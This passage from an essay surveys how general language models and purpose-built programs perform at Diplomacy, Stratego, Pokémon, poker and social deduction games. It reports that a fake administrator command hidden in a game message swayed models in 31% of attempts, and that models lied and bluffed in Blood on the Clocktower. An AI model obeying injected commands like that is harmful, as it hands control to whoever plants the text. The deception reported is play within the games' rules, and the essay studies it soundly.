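The experiment can't separate size from other differences between the models. The developers of several of them have not disclosed parameter counts. The paper sorts its models into large, medium and small, but it puts one 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 in the large group and a later version of the same size in the medium group. Kimi K2, one of the two best players, is also in the medium group, and the paper calls it "smaller" although it has about a trillion parameters. The large group includes models trained to reason, such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1, while most of the small ones had no such training. None was a base model.

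The scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the models' ratings on LMArena, which measures general appeal, not size. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

Changing the prompt made a larger difference than switching between many of the models. General models wasted many turns by ordering their units to hold their positions. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions in three steps, making them more aggressive each time and finally telling the model that holding never wins. The share of hold orders from Mistral-Small, another 24-billion-parameter model, fell from 59% to 24%. Devstral-Small went from winning 3 games out of 10 as France to winning 9, an improvement that would happen by chance only about one time in 50. The comparison of 13 models used the plain instructions, so it partly measured how aggressive each model is by default.

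Negotiation also made differences in skill harder to see. o3 finished 3.1 points ahead of Kimi K2 when the players could not negotiate, but only 0.65 points ahead when they could, a gap well within the range of luck. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it less likely to take their territory. Cicero could in principle avoid this problem, because it could plan an attack before choosing what to say.

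The models were also easy to manipulate. In a separate test, one model, playing Turkey, tried to win over six hostile powers run by Mistral-Small. Lying softened their attitude in 11% of attempts, while a fake administrator's command hidden in the message did so in 31%.

We can't tell from these results how far general models are from Cicero's level of play, because the general models played against other language models, Cicero played against people, and the two never played each other.

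### Learning Stratego from 163 million games

Stratego has no conversation and far more hidden information. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of various ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until the piece fights. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker.

Hidden information makes it hard even to define a good move. Advancing a weak piece as if it were strong works only if the player also advances strong pieces often enough to be believed. The bluff's value therefore depends on what she would have done with other pieces, so a program has to get right both which moves it makes and how often it makes them.

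*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, a program that learned Stratego entirely by playing against itself, starting with no knowledge of how people play. One network learned to arrange the pieces, and another learned to move them and to predict who would win.

Self-play can cycle through the same strategies when information is hidden. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player may learn to beat rock with paper, then paper with scissors, then scissors with rock. Ataraxos avoided this by pulling its strategy towards random play and limiting the size of each change. Both the pull and the changes started large and shrank during training, so the program improved quickly at first and kept improving.

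After this training, a further network learned to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. The self-play games supplied the correct answers, because the researchers' software knew where every piece was. In a real game, Ataraxos uses these guesses to search:

1. It generates many possible arrangements of the hidden pieces, with likelier ones appearing more often.
2. For each candidate move, it plays the game forward from these arrangements, using its own move network for both sides.
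3. It averages the predicted results for each move and shifts its probabilities towards the moves that did best.
4. It picks a move at random according to the new probabilities.

Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4 against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated player in Stratego's history. It spent about 1.3 seconds per move looking 40 moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, and playing out 1,000 continuations. The series lasted three weeks, which gave Niemeijer time to look for weaknesses, and he knew that the program would not adapt. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against people attending the event.

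The main training run used 163 million games and took one week on 16 high-end graphics processors. Training the whole system cost a few thousand dollars. An earlier industry project had used about 30 times as many games and 500 times as much computing power without reaching the level of the best human players. This suggests that even among programs that learn by self-play, a better method can matter more than additional games and computing power.

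Ataraxos infers hidden pieces and searches future moves on the assumption that its opponent plays as it would. It can therefore beat the world's best player, Niemeijer, without modelling how he in particular plays. Such opponent modelling is one of the abilities that make up strategic reasoning, but a strong enough fixed strategy makes it unnecessary for winning this kind of game. A player who exploited Niemeijer's habits might still have won by even more.

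Search isn't always needed either. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a network trained to play an online war game in which players see only part of the map. The network used the transformer architecture, as language models do, and learned only from wins and losses. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

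### Pokémon battles

In competitive Pokémon, both players choose their moves at the same time, chance affects the outcome, and much of the opponent's team stays hidden until it appears in play. The internet is full of advice on the game, so language models are trained on a great deal of it. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 competition with more than 100 teams. In the battle section, general and purpose-built players competed on the same server under two sets of rules, Gen 1 and Gen 9.

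All the top entrants used reinforcement learning or search, and none relied on a language model's reasoning. This result somewhat overstates the gap between purpose-built players and language models. The organizers had released strong players trained by reinforcement learning, and teams that built on them took 13 of the 16 places in the finals. Language models also often ran low on time and switched to a simpler backup method, or lost on time. The organizers have since added a ranking with almost unlimited thinking time, but they still report that purpose-built players are far ahead of language models, even when software helps the model search.

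The organizers' own players show that size can matter little once a program trains on the game itself. Their score is the estimated chance of beating a randomly chosen human opponent on the game's main online server.

| Purpose-built player | Parameters | Released | Gen 1 | Gen 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyntheticRLV2 | 200 million | September 2024 | 77% | – |
| Abra | 57 million | July 2025 | – | 50% |
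| Kadabra3 | 57 million | September 2025 | 80% | 64% |
| Kakuna | 142 million | December 2025 | 82% | 71% |

Kadabra3 has the same number of parameters as Abra but scored 14 points higher in Gen 9, and it did slightly better in Gen 1 than a player more than three times its size. The organizers kept adding self-play battles to the training data, and they also changed the architecture and refined the learning method. By early 2026, they had 18 million artificial battles and 4 million human ones. Their best players were competitive with top humans but not yet superhuman.

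Foul Play, which won the Gen 9 final by 50 games to 14, relied on search and a hand-written formula for judging positions. It looked ten or more turns ahead along promising lines. It also kept a list of the items each opposing Pokémon might carry and crossed off those it could rule out as the battle went on. For example, some boots protect their wearer from traps, so a Pokémon hurt by a trap can't be wearing them. A language model may be able to state this rule and still fail to apply it on turn 30.

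Skill at Pokémon was also only loosely related to other abilities. Karten and colleagues compared the battle scores of 16 language models with their scores on 49 standard tests. The correlations had an average strength of 0.45, and some models that did very well on the tests did badly in battle. So even if scale raises scores on those tests, it may not raise battle scores by as much.

Adding search to a language model can make up for its smaller size. *PokéChamp* (2025) describes a system in which a language model suggests moves, predicts the opponent's replies and evaluates the resulting positions, while a conventional program organizes the search. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the system won 64% of its games against the previous best language-model player, which used the much larger GPT-4o. Its best result against that opponent was 76%.

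### Poker against a superhuman opponent

Poker allows a more precise measurement. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models play two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program trained on hundreds of millions of hands of self-play. Each model played 5,000 hands without calculators or other tools, and a statistical correction removed much of the effect of luck. The results are in big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per 100 hands. A strong professional typically wins about 5 against ordinary opponents.

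| Player | Result per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −16.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −17.8 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −18.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 |
| Folding every hand | −64.6 |
| GPT-4o | −64.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | −107.9 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −189.7 |

GPT-4 lost more than it would have by folding every hand. GPT-5.3, released less than three years later, lost about an eighth as much as GPT-4. Provost and colleagues stress that all the models still play far worse than their program, which their company sells as a training tool for poker players.

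By their own figures, GTO Wizard AI beat Slumbot, the winner of the last annual computer poker championship, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands in 2022. The best general models lost to GTO Wizard AI at about the same rate, so they had apparently caught up with a good purpose-built player from 2018, though they remained well short of the best one. This comparison is indirect, since two players who lose equally to a third are not necessarily equal, and GTO Wizard AI may have improved since 2022.

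It is unclear how much of this came from size. GPT-5.4 Nano is presumably smaller than GPT-5.4 Mini and lost far more. But the full GPT-5.4 reasoned at length and Mini did not reason at all, so the gap of 90 between them can't be attributed to size alone. More reasoning seems to have helped little beyond a certain point. GPT-5.3 cost $1,041 to run at its extra-high setting and $288 at its high setting, but the difference in results was within the margin of error.

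Some of the remaining losses came from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 got the suits of its own hand wrong about 2% of the time. It also played too predictably. When it raised an opponent's opening bet, it nearly always held one of the best hands, so an observant opponent could fold. GTO Wizard AI plays a fixed strategy and doesn't exploit such habits, so the models might lose more to an opponent that did. In the small invented card games, leading models had broken even against equilibrium strategies, so they seem to struggle more with the size and detail of full poker than with hidden cards.

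### A solver in place of a larger model

Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, compare model sizes more cleanly. They tested three instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models in two simpler forms of poker: Leduc hold'em, which uses a very small deck, and limit Texas hold'em, which uses the full deck with fixed bet sizes. In each game, the models played against four purpose-built programs. One of the Leduc programs was CFR+, which approaches equilibrium by repeatedly increasing the probability of moves that would have done better than its current strategy.

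| Model | Leduc, average | Leduc, against CFR+ | Limit hold'em, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | −135.5 | −114.0 | −205.8 |
| 7 billion | −73.0 | −68.5 | −121.6 |
| 72 billion | −9.1 | −25.0 | −44.6 |
| 7 billion, with a solver | +6.8 | −3.0 | +45.0 |

The numbers are chips won or lost over 100 games. Losses shrank steadily as the models grew, which is good evidence that size helps within a family. The 72-billion-parameter model nearly broke even in Leduc. Dai and colleagues interpret the remaining loss to CFR+ as a failure of game-theoretic reasoning, but 100 games are too few to be sure. If four chips change hands in a typical game, luck alone could shift the total by about 40. The stronger evidence is that all eight language models in the study lost to CFR+.

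Size improved some parts of the models' reasoning more than others. Another language model graded their explanations from 0 to 2. In Leduc, the score for getting facts right, such as the strength of a hand, rose from 0.18 to 1.23 between the smallest and the largest Qwen model. The score for reasoning from principles instead of rules of thumb rose from 0.53 to 0.95 at 7 billion parameters, and then only to 1.03 at 72 billion.

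The last row of the table comes from ToolPoker, in which the 7-billion-parameter model learned to consult a solver, a program that calculates equilibrium moves. It outplayed the model ten times its size and almost matched the solver. The solver supplied the moves, so ToolPoker's strength came from an attached specialist system, as QUEEN's did in chess. The results therefore show little about what the language model learned, beyond when to consult the solver and how to explain its answers.

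Dai and colleagues also tried self-play without a solver available during play. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 examples of expert play, then trained it by having it play itself for a win-or-lose reward. Its average result against a mixed group of opponents improved from −28.8 to +10.7 in Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards, but fell from −47.9 to −72.6 in Leduc. When they replaced the win-or-lose reward with a solver's grade for each move, the Leduc result improved to −9.8.

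Adding self-play therefore does not always work. The programs that succeed with only a final reward play an enormous number of games. A language model writes hundreds of words before each move, so it gets far less practice for the same money. Having GPT-5.4 play 5,000 hands of poker cost $1,915, nearly as much as the whole training of Ataraxos.

### Games played in conversation

Games that consist mostly of talk may have no strong purpose-built player to compare general models with. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves, and the villagers try to identify them through discussion and votes. Self-play from scratch would hardly work here, because an untrained model would never produce a convincing lie by chance.

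Kelly reports that Game Arena, the public contest run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle, added Werewolf and poker in February 2026. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash took the top two places in Werewolf, partly by noticing when a player's votes contradicted their claims. In both games, language models play against each other, so the results can rank the models but can't measure how far the best one is from an expert.

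In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) ran many matches of Blood on the Clocktower, a more complicated relative of Werewolf. Recent models coordinated elaborate schemes and improvised inventive bluffs, while other models worked out who was lying. Patel also saw limits in their long-term strategy.

*MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a competition that bears more directly on the question of size. Seventy-six teams submitted 944 agents for four games, including a three-player prisoner's dilemma with conversation and Secret Mafia, which resembles Werewolf. One division allowed any model, while the other allowed only open-weight models with fewer than 9 billion parameters so that teams could test how much training and design can achieve without size.

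The successful agents often relied on software that structured their decisions, which is another reason not to treat their ranking as a ranking of models. Agents also broke the rules often enough to distort some results. In Secret Mafia, a few agents made so many invalid moves that others could rise in the ranking just by avoiding errors. Rankings were more trustworthy in the prisoner's dilemma and Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing troops among battlefields.

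### Moving to a new game

Ataraxos shows that self-play and search are enough for Stratego, but a specialist's win doesn't settle whether a much larger language model could catch up. In poker, language models have improved so much, whatever the cause, that a forecast based on GPT-4's results would have been badly wrong within three years.

The specialists' results suggest that scaling alone is an inefficient way to excel at any one game. A general model has to learn Stratego from whatever people have written about it, while Ataraxos learned from the consequences of 208 billion positions and moves. No plausible collection of human text contains comparable data. If training on more text eventually produced a player that strong, it would have to make the model much better at working out consequences for itself.

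Purpose-built programs lose their advantage when the game changes. Sokota and colleagues used the same techniques to build leading programs for a shorter form of Stratego, the cooperative card game Hanabi, and *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third, but they had to train separate networks for each game. The Stratego program can't play card games, while a general model can start playing a newly invented game as soon as it has read the rules.

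The techniques also need a fast and accurate simulator, a program that can play the game millions of times. According to a summary in the MIT News article *With most information hidden, the game Stratego had stumped AI*, Ataraxos could one day help people make real decisions when some information is hidden. That seems plausible for problems with clear rules. Nobody has an accurate simulator of a trade negotiation or a border dispute, because it would have to include realistic people. A language model might simulate those people, as one wrote Cicero's messages, and then the language model's quality would matter again.

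A general model might also get around its weakness by writing a specialized program to play for it. McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, gave leading models one hour to write a program that plays StarCraft, a fast war game. GPT-6 Astra wrote the best programs, but they won only 7% of their games against the three strongest programs written by people. An hour is very little time for such a task. The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it had run against strong opponents during that hour.
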